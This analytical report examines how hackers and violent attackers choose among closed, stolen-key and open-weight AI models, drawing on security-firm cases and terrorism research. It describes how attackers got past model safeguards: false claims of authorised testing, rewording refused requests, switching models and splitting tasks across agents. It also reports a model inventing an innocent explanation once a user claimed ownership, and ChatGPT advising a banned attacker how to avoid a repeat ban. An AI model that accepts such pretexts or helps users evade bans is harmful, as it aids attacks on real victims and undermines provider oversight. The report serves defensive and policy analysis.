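The price of vetted accounts may be an early example. OpenAI and Anthropic give approved security professionals access with fewer restrictions to test defences. One forum member called such access to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 the only stable option, "even if Fable 5 is smarter", because a smart model is useless if nobody can get past its restrictions. This fits one explanation for why Anthropic found no hacking on Fable, which is that attackers expected it to refuse. Several people asked how to get a vetted account, and one claimed to have paid $500. A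 seller then offered them at $140 and raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not verify any of this, and a seller has an incentive to exaggerate demand.

The same seller's discounted access keys would remove much of the price advantage of open-weight models. At 80% off, running AISI's long simulated attack on Claude Opus would cost $17, which is less than on GLM-5.2 but far more than on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

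### What thieves gain from a stolen key

An access key, or API key, is a secret code that a customer's software uses to send requests to a model, which are billed to the customer's account. Anyone who obtains the code can use it. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, a thief gains something to sell, free computing and cover. In the hacking cases it describes, the keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic's own systems were not breached.

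#### Resale value

Thieves sell keys to brokers, who often supply fraudulent resellers. The resellers use each key until it stops working and then replace it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, collected and sold stolen credentials on a large scale.

Buyers can become victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. An offender who says on a forum that Claude helped with a crime may therefore be sincere but mistaken about which model they used.

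#### Free computing

Running many AI agents at once can take a lot of computing power, and attackers who use a stolen key make someone else pay for it. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, found AI keys while breaking into companies and moved their own work onto them. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

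GTG-50020 did the same. This Russian-speaking group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. It then stole keys for several providers' models from a single AI vendor. This is the group mentioned earlier that tried and failed to get an unreleased Claude model. The stolen keys were valuable in themselves because the group could use them to continue its attacks.

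Stolen access also lets criminals use AI models at a scale few could reach on their own machines. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. A local model on a single server would take far longer to answer them. CrowdStrike also reported a 171% rise in crime aimed at cloud systems, but that figure combines the abuse of AI models with password theft, cryptocurrency mining and other offences, so it doesn't measure how fast theft of AI access is growing.

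In a separate experiment, CrowdStrike deliberately left login details for a cloud account in public view. Someone took them and used the account to try to reach a Claude model in seven regions of the world. Evidently some thieves now look for AI access when they break into an ordinary cloud account.

#### Cover

When an offender uses a stolen key, the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's owner. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, relied on this in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist worked alone and used Claude for a month, entirely through stolen keys, against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks.

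Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. One was a platform for managing political campaigns, from which the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined stolen records with older leaks to build a dark-web service where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement. An ordinary paid account would have tied this work to a payment method, and possibly to a person.

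### How stolen access weakens monitoring

When criminals use stolen access to a closed model, the provider's automatic filters can still flag harmful requests, and the provider can still disable the key. But the name and payment details on the account belong to a victim, so the provider is less likely to identify the criminal from its logs.

This changes the choice between a closed and a local model. Plotters fear being identified, so the perceived-detection term in the earlier formula has to reflect the chance of identification. The plotter in that example would use a closed model only if the perceived chance of detection was below 2.8%. If only one detection in ten led to the plotter's name, that threshold would rise to 28%. Careful offenders can therefore have good reason to stay with a monitored model, provided they use it in someone else's name.

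Stolen access doesn't fully hide its users, because people also reveal themselves through what they ask and how they work. Anthropic could tell that the hacktivist was a single French speaker, even though the keys belonged to other people. It also linked several aliases to a ShinyHunters affiliate who had exposed details of the servers used in the attacks. The affiliate ran a shop for stolen payment cards from a website named after the French national police. Buyers of stolen access also risk being identified through the seller, who may know who they are and could later be arrested.

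The owner of a stolen key can also cancel it at any time, for example after noticing an unexpected bill. Stolen access gives an offender the abilities of a closed model with some of the anonymity of a local one, but only while the key works.

Nobody knows how long that usually is. The three weeks and the month in Anthropic's cases come from thieves Anthropic eventually caught. A thief who uses a busy company's key sparingly may never be noticed, and the company may assume its own staff ran up the extra cost.

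### Identity checks and key security

Providers can ask customers to prove their identity. This makes it harder for people who open accounts in their own or invented names to keep returning after bans, but it does little about stolen keys, whose owners may have already passed the checks. People can also sell verified accounts. GTG-50020 kept a stock of accounts that had passed automated identity checks on exchanges and online marketplaces. Those were not AI accounts, but a group with that skill would probably try to pass AI companies' checks as well.

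Higher account prices alone would not drive every criminal away from closed models. Suppose the fraudster in the earlier example, who stood to make $10,000, had to pay $600 for an account and another $600 to replace it after a ban. The closed model would still be worth $2,140, compared with $1,200 for the local one. Higher prices would affect someone who earns $50 from each scam and loses accounts every week much more.

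An identity check at sign-up is more useful if the provider keeps monitoring the account, because the check alone doesn't discourage the holder from selling it. A vetted security company has a recognisable pattern of work, so a buyer who uses its account to attack unrelated businesses will stand out. The provider can then question the original holder, who has a reputation to protect.

Better key security would help prevent the theft itself, but customers have to do most of that work. Anthropic advises them to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels. Spending limits would cap what a thief could use, and keys that expire quickly would be worth less to a reseller. Providers can help by warning customers about sudden changes in use, such as a burst of 200,000 requests in two minutes, which should be easy to notice.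 A thief who copies the owner's usual pattern of use would be harder to detect.

If stolen keys became scarce, thieves who mainly wanted free computing could switch to a cheap hosted open-weight model, where the host could still see their requests. Those who wanted to hide would have more reason to run a model themselves. Protecting keys would still spare companies from paying for other people's attacks, even if some attackers moved to models that no provider monitors.

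## What investigators found on attackers' own machines

Hackers who use AI agents often leave records behind, because the agents store their settings, notes and past conversations as ordinary files. A hacker who leaves a server open to the internet can expose all of these files. They may show every model the hacker set up, whichever company made it, so they can fill gaps left by company reports and forum posts.

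### The operator in Zhuhai

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai, in southern China. The hacker used Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer, with DeepSeek as the model, and sent the agent instructions over Telegram. In response to one instruction, the agent put the hacker's whole home folder online instead of a separate folder, which let Unit 42 read access keys, target lists, attack programs and the agent's own records.

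The fullest record covers a session on 7 May 2026, and Unit 42 found no human instructions in it after the initial task. DeepSeek began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 copies online and one vulnerable version, but that target's settings blocked the attack. DeepSeek then compared ten families of software and moved on to n8n, a popular automation tool with 25,209 copies exposed in China. It sampled about 100 of them, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Their settings also blocked the attack, and the record ends without a break-in.

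The hacker's manual attacks were more successful than the autonomous ones. Unit 42 confirmed that the manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The hacker also returned to a government body in Malaysia over several days. Together, the manual and autonomous operations tried to exploit more than 460 targets. The true number of victims may be higher, because the hacker had deleted the list of targets for one batch of attacks.

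Unit 42 argued that the autonomous attacks failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. It also estimated that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. But finding targets that an attack will work on is a large part of a hacker's job, and the agent failed at it twice.

#### Which models the hacker tried

The hacker had also set up Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and a tool called Qwen Code that could use four Chinese models: Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. The Claude Code history had only ten entries, which were checks of the model and the connection and one request to install software. Qwen Code had two sessions.

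Codex's role is harder to assess because Unit 42 recovered no conversations with it, and the hacker had changed a setting to limit stored responses. But the hacker had given Codex full access to folders used for developing attacks, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders corresponded to the campaigns that succeeded. The "manual" break-ins, which a person ran, may therefore have involved some AI-written code, though Unit 42 couldn't verify that Codex had helped.

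OpenAI gave Unit 42 information that was not on the server. It said its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that continued attempts had led it to disable an account it believed was linked to the campaign. This happened before Unit 42 contacted the company.

Some retellings of this case go beyond the evidence. The recovered Claude history contains no request to attack anything, so it doesn't show that Claude refused one. Yet the consulting firm Enterprise DNA wrote that the hacker first tried to build the same attack system with Claude and OpenAI's models, and that both refused. The hacker used DeepSeek through its developer's hosted service, where the developer could have closed the account, but Enterprise DNA attributed the choice of DeepSeek to its open weights, which let anyone remove its safeguards.

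The hacker sent requests for Claude and Codex through a third-party proxy but connected to DeepSeek and Qwen directly. Unit 42 thought the proxy was meant to make the hacker harder to trace. It would also have bypassed Anthropic's and OpenAI's blocks on users in China. The hacker was willing to let a Chinese company see attacks on Chinese targets, which suggests the hacker had little fear of being monitored in China.

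Unit 42 concluded that the American companies' controls had probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model. That is plausible, but DeepSeek was also cheap and available in China without a proxy, and the hacker already used it in a project called 1DayNews to filter news about software flaws. Nothing recovered from the server shows whether the hacker chose DeepSeek before or after OpenAI's refusals.

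### Four groups that mostly used Claude

In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had left their AI systems open on web servers. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, in attacks between May and August, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story about the research.

A group working in Spanish and English broke into at least 15 Argentine health care organisations. It used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one agent directing the attack and another carrying it out. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia. It relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat. It reached Claude through a reseller's proxy in China and had other AI tools as fallbacks.

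The Russian-speaking and Indonesian-speaking groups had less technical skill and used publicly available tools, but they also broke into several targets. The Indonesian-speaking group, the least sophisticated of the four, compromised multiple Indonesian government sites and a Bangladeshi one.

All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by falsely claiming the work was authorised security testing. They also exploited differences between models. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED that protections vary even among models from one company. Some of this switching could therefore have been between Claude models, as when the biology researcher moved to Anthropic's weaker models after filters blocked the stronger ones.

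The groups almost always used older models. Meyers attributed this partly to cost, noting that ordinary businesses also use older models where they can. According to CrowdStrike's report, quoted in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026), the success of the two less skilled groups suggested that the main barrier to expanding an AI-run hacking campaign is the budget for tokens, not the difficulty of engineering.

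If money is the main limit, it is surprising that the groups didn't rely more on DeepSeek, which costs far less at list prices. Discounted or stolen access may have reduced the difference. Claude may also have needed fewer attempts to do the same work, in which case DeepSeek's lower price per token wouldn't necessarily have made a successful attack cheaper. The published accounts of the four groups aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

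The hacker who broke into Mexican government systems likewise used more than one closed model, Claude and ChatGPT, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Both services are monitored, so switching from either one to the other would have given the hacker no more privacy, except by splitting the record between two companies.

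### What recovered conversations show

In 2026 Cisco Talos analysed prompt histories that hackers had exposed by mistake. The histories came from coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the hackers mostly used closed models.

Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. Most users got the model to comply by making a simple, unverified claim, such as that they owned the system they wanted to attack. In one case, a model correctly warned that a bulk-mailing project was close to phishing. When the user claimed that the tens of millions of addresses came from an old website of theirs, the model reversed its assessment and invented an innocent explanation for evidence to the contrary.

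A refusal can also come too late. One novice asked for a tool to test a home network against floods of traffic, and the model built it. The model started to object only when it became clear from the conversation that the user was connecting large numbers of Android televisions to the tool. Talos thought the user already controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model kept objecting as the user argued, but the basic tool already existed, so the refusals mainly made it harder to fix and improve. That mattered because the user couldn't do that work alone.

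A Spanish-speaking hacker built an agent with its own persona and memory to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside Telegram, probably to steal cryptocurrency. The first model refused. After spending a long time trying to persuade it, the hacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The agent then copied one application's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. Talos did not report that any money left the wallets.

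Other refusals held, at least for a particular request. The model refused to help a Portuguese-speaking user in Brazil, who may have been doing some legitimate security work, with a form to steal passwords and an attack on a live website. In other conversations, it accepted the user's short claims of ownership and helped with password guessing, which tried around 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Talos is right that the safeguards were inconsistent, but its broader remark that they accomplished little doesn't fit every case it describes.

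Users' skill made a large difference. The attackers using Hephaestus, a set of AI agents that could run a break-in from start to finish, compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, with almost no sign of refusals. They had divided the work so that no single agent saw the whole plan. Novices more often produced tools that technically worked but couldn't improve them.

### Attacks on models that did not refuse

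Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign built on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing computer security. Cairn gives a model a goal, and the model chooses one action at a time until it succeeds, it runs out of options, or the operator stops it.

The lone Zhuhai hacker's autonomous attacks had failed in May, but the Cairn campaign often succeeded. According to Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. They gained access to or took data from ten, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. The targets included seven organisations in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three in defence or defence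 policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 thought that one person or a small team ran the whole campaign, probably to collect intelligence for China, though it had only moderate confidence in the link to China.

The attackers used GLM-5.2 for 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro for four. They seem to have compared the models, and they switched from Flash to Pro when they retried targets that had withstood earlier attempts. Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused, so they switched to get a more capable model.

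At an American teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records. At an industry standards body, the attackers collected dozens of working logins and overwrote a live ballot document. They mostly exploited familiar problems, such as weak passwords, badly configured cloud services and old software flaws. Human preparation also helped, since the instructions for one target already contained shared passwords and the addresses of its remote-access systems.

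*AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three other attackers have used Cairn, with aims that included financial theft.

Attackers can use the same framework with different models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that ran another security-testing framework, ARTEX, with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Bot Mutiny reported in November that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. A different attacker used ARTEX with Claude agents against South Korean banks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of BleepingComputer's reporting. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) confirms that the attacker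 stole data.

The cases differ in how much they reveal about access and refusals:

| Actor | Models | Hosted or local | Refusals met | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai operator | DeepSeek; others tried or configured | DeepSeek hosted by its developer | From OpenAI | Kept trying until OpenAI disabled an account; ran autonomous attacks with DeepSeek | Recovered autonomous attacks failed; manual ones succeeded |
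| Spanish- and English-speaking group | Claude, DeepSeek | Claude hosted; DeepSeek unclear | Got past safeguards | Used several models | At least 15 health care organisations breached |
| Chinese-speaking group | Mainly Claude; some DeepSeek | Claude through a reseller; DeepSeek unclear | Got past safeguards | Kept other AI tools as fallbacks | Government targets breached in two countries |
| Russian- and Indonesian-speaking groups | Claude, DeepSeek or both | Unclear | Got past safeguards | Sometimes used cruder prompts | Several targets breached |
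| Novice with Android televisions | One model, not named | Hosted | After the tool existed | Kept arguing | Working tool, hard to improve |
| Spanish-speaking Telegram hacker | A refusing model, then an uncensored one | Unclear | Yes | Switched | Application database copied |
| Cairn operator | GLM, DeepSeek | Unclear | None | Moved to a stronger model for harder targets | 10 of at least 19 organisations breached |
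| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Unclear | Unclear | Used both | Two foreign ministries breached |
| Mexican government hacker | Claude, ChatGPT | Hosted | Unclear | Used both | Government systems breached |

### What a switch cost the attacker

For hackers who already use agents, changing models appears to take little effort. The agent program is usually separate from the model, so an attacker can change the model and keep the same tools, notes and targets. The Zhuhai operator had already configured several models, and the Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's research had fallbacks for when Claude was unavailable.

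The Spanish-speaking Telegram hacker lost time mainly while arguing with the model that refused, and saved time after switching to the uncensored one. In the earlier formula for safeguards, this is a blocked attempt that moved to an alternative good enough for the job. A refusal still delays the crime if the user spends hours arguing with the model, but only until the user learns that another model will comply. The same person would probably go straight to the uncensored model next time.

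The novice with the televisions would have found switching harder, because everything depended on one model continuing to fix the tool, and the novice may not have known how to set up an alternative. So the people who could switch most easily could also do the most with the new model. Similarly, in the dark-web markets, the heaviest users were the most likely to move.

An attacker using a weaker model might also compromise fewer victims, but the recovered files rarely allow a test of this. DeepSeek failed in Zhuhai because of the targets' settings, and Claude might have failed on them too. The Cairn campaign had a much higher success rate with DeepSeek and GLM, but it used different software against different targets. To measure what attackers lose by leaving a closed model, researchers would need to run closed and open-weight models against the same targets with the same tools.

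Deepwatch, another security company, described an operation that avoided this loss by dividing the work. DeepSeek V4 Pro analysed the targets and rewrote attack programs when they failed, while Claude Code ran commands on the computers. The attackers gave DeepSeek the work that Claude was more likely to refuse. They still had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the rest, and Anthropic could still monitor that part of the attack.

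### Whose records come to light

Investigators found these attackers because the attackers left files where others could read them. More careful attackers are missing from the records, and they may choose models differently. Someone who runs a model on an offline computer has no server to leave open, so the records can't show how common local use is.

The Talos collection has a further bias towards closed models, because it drew on prompt histories from applications that mostly connect to them. Unit 42's cases instead lean towards Chinese models. Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) examines another criminal who got around safety controls, again in a case involving DeepSeek and Hermes Agent. Adding up the cases from different companies would not give a reliable share for either kind of model.

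The records on an attacker's machine can be incomplete, even when the attacker is careless. The Zhuhai operator limited Codex's stored responses and emptied attack folders after use, but left long DeepSeek records, so the server's files probably make DeepSeek's part in the work look larger than it was. The files also can't show why a conversation stopped. Only OpenAI could confirm that it had disabled an account, and a similar ban by another company could look as if the attacker had lost interest.

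The evidence is also mostly about hackers, who need servers and use agents that log everything. A scammer typing into an app, or a person planning violence, leaves no comparable folder on the internet.

### Have open-weight models changed the risk?

In autumn 2026 these cases entered a debate over whether publishing the weights of capable hacking models had made the world noticeably more dangerous. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that it had not. GLM-5.3 was by then roughly as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking skill caused alarm in April, and Lambert saw little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but he expected an acceleration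 rather than a sudden jump in risk.

Lambert was responding to warnings like one from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later made a more limited claim, that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors. Lambert's claim and theirs could both be true, since attackers can become more capable without causing a disaster.

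A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his position but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He accepted that he should have defined "fine", which understates a period of expensive repairs and instability. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted such a period without predicting catastrophe.

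He stayed calm mainly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, works only if someone visits the attacker's website. CrowdStrike similarly expected obstacles to limit immediate widespread attacks exploiting PHP2Shell, one of the most prominent October flaws. The number of flaws disclosed is also an ambiguous measure of harm, because defenders find and report flaws too, often with closed models.

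The recovered cases fit Lambert's idea of an acceleration fairly well. Unit 42 found that AI had increased the number of targets attacked through Cairn but not the complexity of the attacks, and Meyers saw no new kinds of flaw in the four groups' work. But speed alone can do serious damage. One operator or small team tried to break into 19 organisations within two weeks, and a human hacker might never have had time to attack many of them. The Cairn operator used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model in Lambert's argument, so this campaign can't show what attackers will do with GLM-5.3.

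It is also unclear how much publishing the weights contributed. The Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek through its developer, which could have offered the same permissive service while keeping the weights private. For that attack, the developer's weak safeguards mattered more than the open weights. Open weights would matter more if the developer began banning attackers, because they could then move to another host.

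Lambert also argued that open models help keep a balance between attackers and defenders. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* gives an example in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help a New York startup analyse an attack by a runaway AI agent, and GLM-5.2 did the analysis instead. Both companies' vetted access for security professionals could meet the same need if defenders get approval before an emergency.

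## AI use in terrorist plots and attacks

People who plan violence rarely leave behind anything like the AI agent files that some hackers left on open servers, so the public learns about their use of AI mostly from police, courts and journalists who have read their conversations. In the best-documented cases, attackers used ChatGPT or another popular hosted chatbot. This may be partly because investigators are less likely to discover the use of a private model.

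### What the case counts include

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of more than 30 public cases, which it links to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The tracker includes only cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, according to a summary by the German crime prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). These criteria cover more than terrorism, because mass violence includes school shootings with no clear ideology, but they appear to leave out people who used AI only for propaganda.

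The tracker's death toll includes people who died in attacks where AI gave some help, even if the attacker would have killed just as many without it. A few mass shootings could account for much of the total. The published totals don't separate closed models from open-weight ones or hosted use from local use, so they can't show which kind attackers prefer.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research centre in The Hague, published a narrower count in October 2026. Its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. One of the most recent arrests was in August 2026 in Montreal, where police alleged that a teenager had used AI in the possible planning of a school attack. Details of that case remain secret.

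*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) described a notable rise in such cases. Some rise was likely even if AI had no effect on terrorism, because far more people now use chatbots and investigators have learned to look for chatbot use. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism in Singapore, told DW (*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, 2026) that he expected more attacks to involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks overall.

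### The Las Vegas explosion

On New Year's Day 2025, an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven people with minor injuries. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reported that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. Police learned this only after the attack. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, he had asked the questions several days before it.

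OpenAI responded that its models are designed to refuse harmful instructions. It said that in this case ChatGPT had given publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activity. Some of his questions were about what he could legally buy, and many law-abiding people ask similar questions.

The soldier had kept a log of surveillance he believed he was under, although officials said nobody was watching him. He still used ChatGPT, and police reported no attempt to hide this. It may not have occurred to him that a chatbot could be monitored. Even the sheriff leading the investigation said he didn't know whether anyone could track how a person uses AI, according to NBC News' *Driver in Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion used ChatGPT to plan blast*. Police in Las Vegas and New York said they had no arrangement for AI companies to alert them when a user asked about carrying out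 an attack.

### What the Tumbler Ridge conversations contained

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting but did not tell the police. In September 2026, Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* published the first detailed report on the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, after reading large parts of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings.

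After opening another account, the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot gave reasons why OpenAI's systems had flagged the earlier conversations and suggested how to avoid a repeat. It sometimes refused later requests, but the attacker repeated or reworded them and got answers. The two accounts contained discussions of weapons, long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious. The last exchanges took place on the day of the attack.

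This attacker clearly knew that OpenAI reviewed conversations and closed accounts, but still went back to ChatGPT. The precautions were meant to avoid another ban, and there is no sign in the published account that the attacker moved to a private model. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some OpenAI safety staff had wanted to alert the police after the first ban, but the attacker had no way of knowing that.

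OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The company failed to recognise a returning user, but O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government doesn't show whether OpenAI's filters also missed the content of the new conversations. If the filters flagged that content and nobody acted, better detection alone would not have helped.

### A school stabbing and a bombing

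In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to DW, he had written a manifesto beforehand with ChatGPT's help. Help with writing contributes little to a stabbing, and a small local model could have provided the same help, but a teenager who already has ChatGPT has little reason to look for one.

Organised attackers have used ChatGPT too. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used it to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The case matters because a cell has more people than a lone attacker who could set up a private model, and more people whom one member's chat history could expose. It is unclear whether ChatGPT refused any of the cell's questions.

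### A murder plan that OpenAI reported

Monitoring can lead to an arrest before anyone gets hurt, as a Florida case unrelated to terrorism shows. A former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI flagged the conversations and alerted the FBI, which led to his arrest, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026).

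The man had repeatedly described his plan in March 2026, including where he might find her, and claimed to have bought several guns. His lawyer later said he owned none. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reported that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring for two of them. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but his messages specified a victim and a deadline, which made OpenAI's decision to call the police easier than in the Tumbler Ridge case.

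### What extremist groups advise

Extremist groups have thought about the risks of AI for longer than the behaviour of lone attackers suggests. In 2023, Islamic State issued a guide to using generative AI securely, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security. In February 2024, a media group associated with al-Qaeda announced a workshop on AI. Tech Against Terrorism's early explainer, *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, noted that hostile actors were already producing guides to language models.

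In 2025 the Islamic State outlet Voice of Khorasan published guidance on how to use AI. Broekaert and Clarke found that by April 2026 some of the group's supporters were recommending local models because nobody could report their questions to the police. These supporters understood that running a model locally keeps the whole conversation from a provider, not just the user's name.

By contrast, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found other extremists on messaging channels sharing links to their chatbot conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A shared account makes it harder to tell who typed a particular question. But it also puts several people's questions in one history, and police who identify one user may be able to find the others.

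### How Boko Haram used commercial models

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both major factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. Most of the use she documented took place in 2024.

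ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that Islamic State helped one faction, the Islamic State West Africa Province, start using AI. Islamic State operatives gave training in person and online from around 2023, and over several years they supplied encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting round restrictions. Factions also set up AI teams of five to 20 people, who questioned the models and passed the answers to fighters.

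The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but the group's paid subscriptions and multiple accounts suggest it mostly used hosted services.

Boko Haram used encryption, which stops soldiers from reading a captured laptop, and multiple accounts, which reduce the damage from a ban. Neither measure stops an AI provider from reading the conversations, so the group either didn't expect providers to pass on what they read or didn't think anyone could act on it. Fighters in northeast Nigeria are already at war with the state, so an American company's report to the police would threaten them much less than it would a plotter in Florida.

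One commander described the models' restrictions as manageable. When a model refused a request, members sometimes reworded it or tried another model. The group therefore switched between commercial models for some requests, but refusals did not push it towards a private one.

Juelich's findings conflict with the common view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI. Her interviewees had first-hand knowledge, and she interviewed many more people than a single court case would involve. But former members may misremember or exaggerate what AI did for them, and interviews can't establish how an attack would have gone without it. AI companies told *The New York Times* that their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024.

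| Case | Tool | Refusals | When outsiders learned of the conversations | Attempts to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | None reported; OpenAI said it gave warnings | After the attack | None reported |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | ChatGPT | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | ChatGPT | Some, which the attacker got round | First account eight months before; second account after | New account and reworded requests |
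| Florida, March 2026 | ChatGPT | Unclear | Before any attack | None reported |
| Boko Haram, mostly 2024 | Several commercial chatbots | Some, which members got round | Mainly when former members gave interviews | Encrypted laptops and multiple accounts |

### Why attackers used monitored chatbots

Convenience is probably the main reason attackers choose commercial models. It fits every case in the table, including Boko Haram, which had money, technical help and time to plan but still bought subscriptions. Attackers have also had little reason to leave these models because of refusals. US federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four popular chatbots to help plan a bombing and a power grid attack, according to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026).

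Convenience includes having a familiar source of encouragement, as well as quick set-up. Dass told DW that lone attackers used to get support from "virtual planners", group members who coached them over social media, and that some now turn to ChatGPT instead. Klein said that a chatbot can validate a person's grievances before they start to plan anything. Someone in that position is already talking to a chatbot when the subject changes to violence, rather than choosing a tool for an attack, and moving to a private model would mean giving up that encouragement.

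Impulsiveness is a weaker explanation for attackers' use of commercial models. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's violent conversations began at least eight months before the shooting, which left ample time to install a local model. The Las Vegas attacker had days, which would have been enough to install a small model. Impulse may still explain particular questions, such as those asked on the day of an attack.

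#### Attackers who expect to die

The attackers in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge both killed themselves. A person who doesn't expect to survive has no reason to fear prison, and one who wants attention may want the public to read their conversations with an AI model. The Las Vegas attacker left notes calling the explosion a "wake up call".

But such a person still has a reason to fear discovery before the attack, because the police could stop it. The plotter in the earlier example shows how much difference this makes. That plotter valued success at $50,000 and had a 30% chance of it with a closed model, which cost $200. A local model gave a 20% chance and cost $800. If discovery would stop the attack but punishment no longer matters, the closed model is better as long as

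15,000·(1 − d) − 200 > 10,000 − 800

where d is the perceived chance of discovery. The plotter would accept any risk below about 37%, compared with 2.6% when arrest also meant a loss of $200,000. An attacker who expects to die could therefore know about monitoring, take it seriously and still prefer ChatGPT.

#### Attackers who don't know about monitoring

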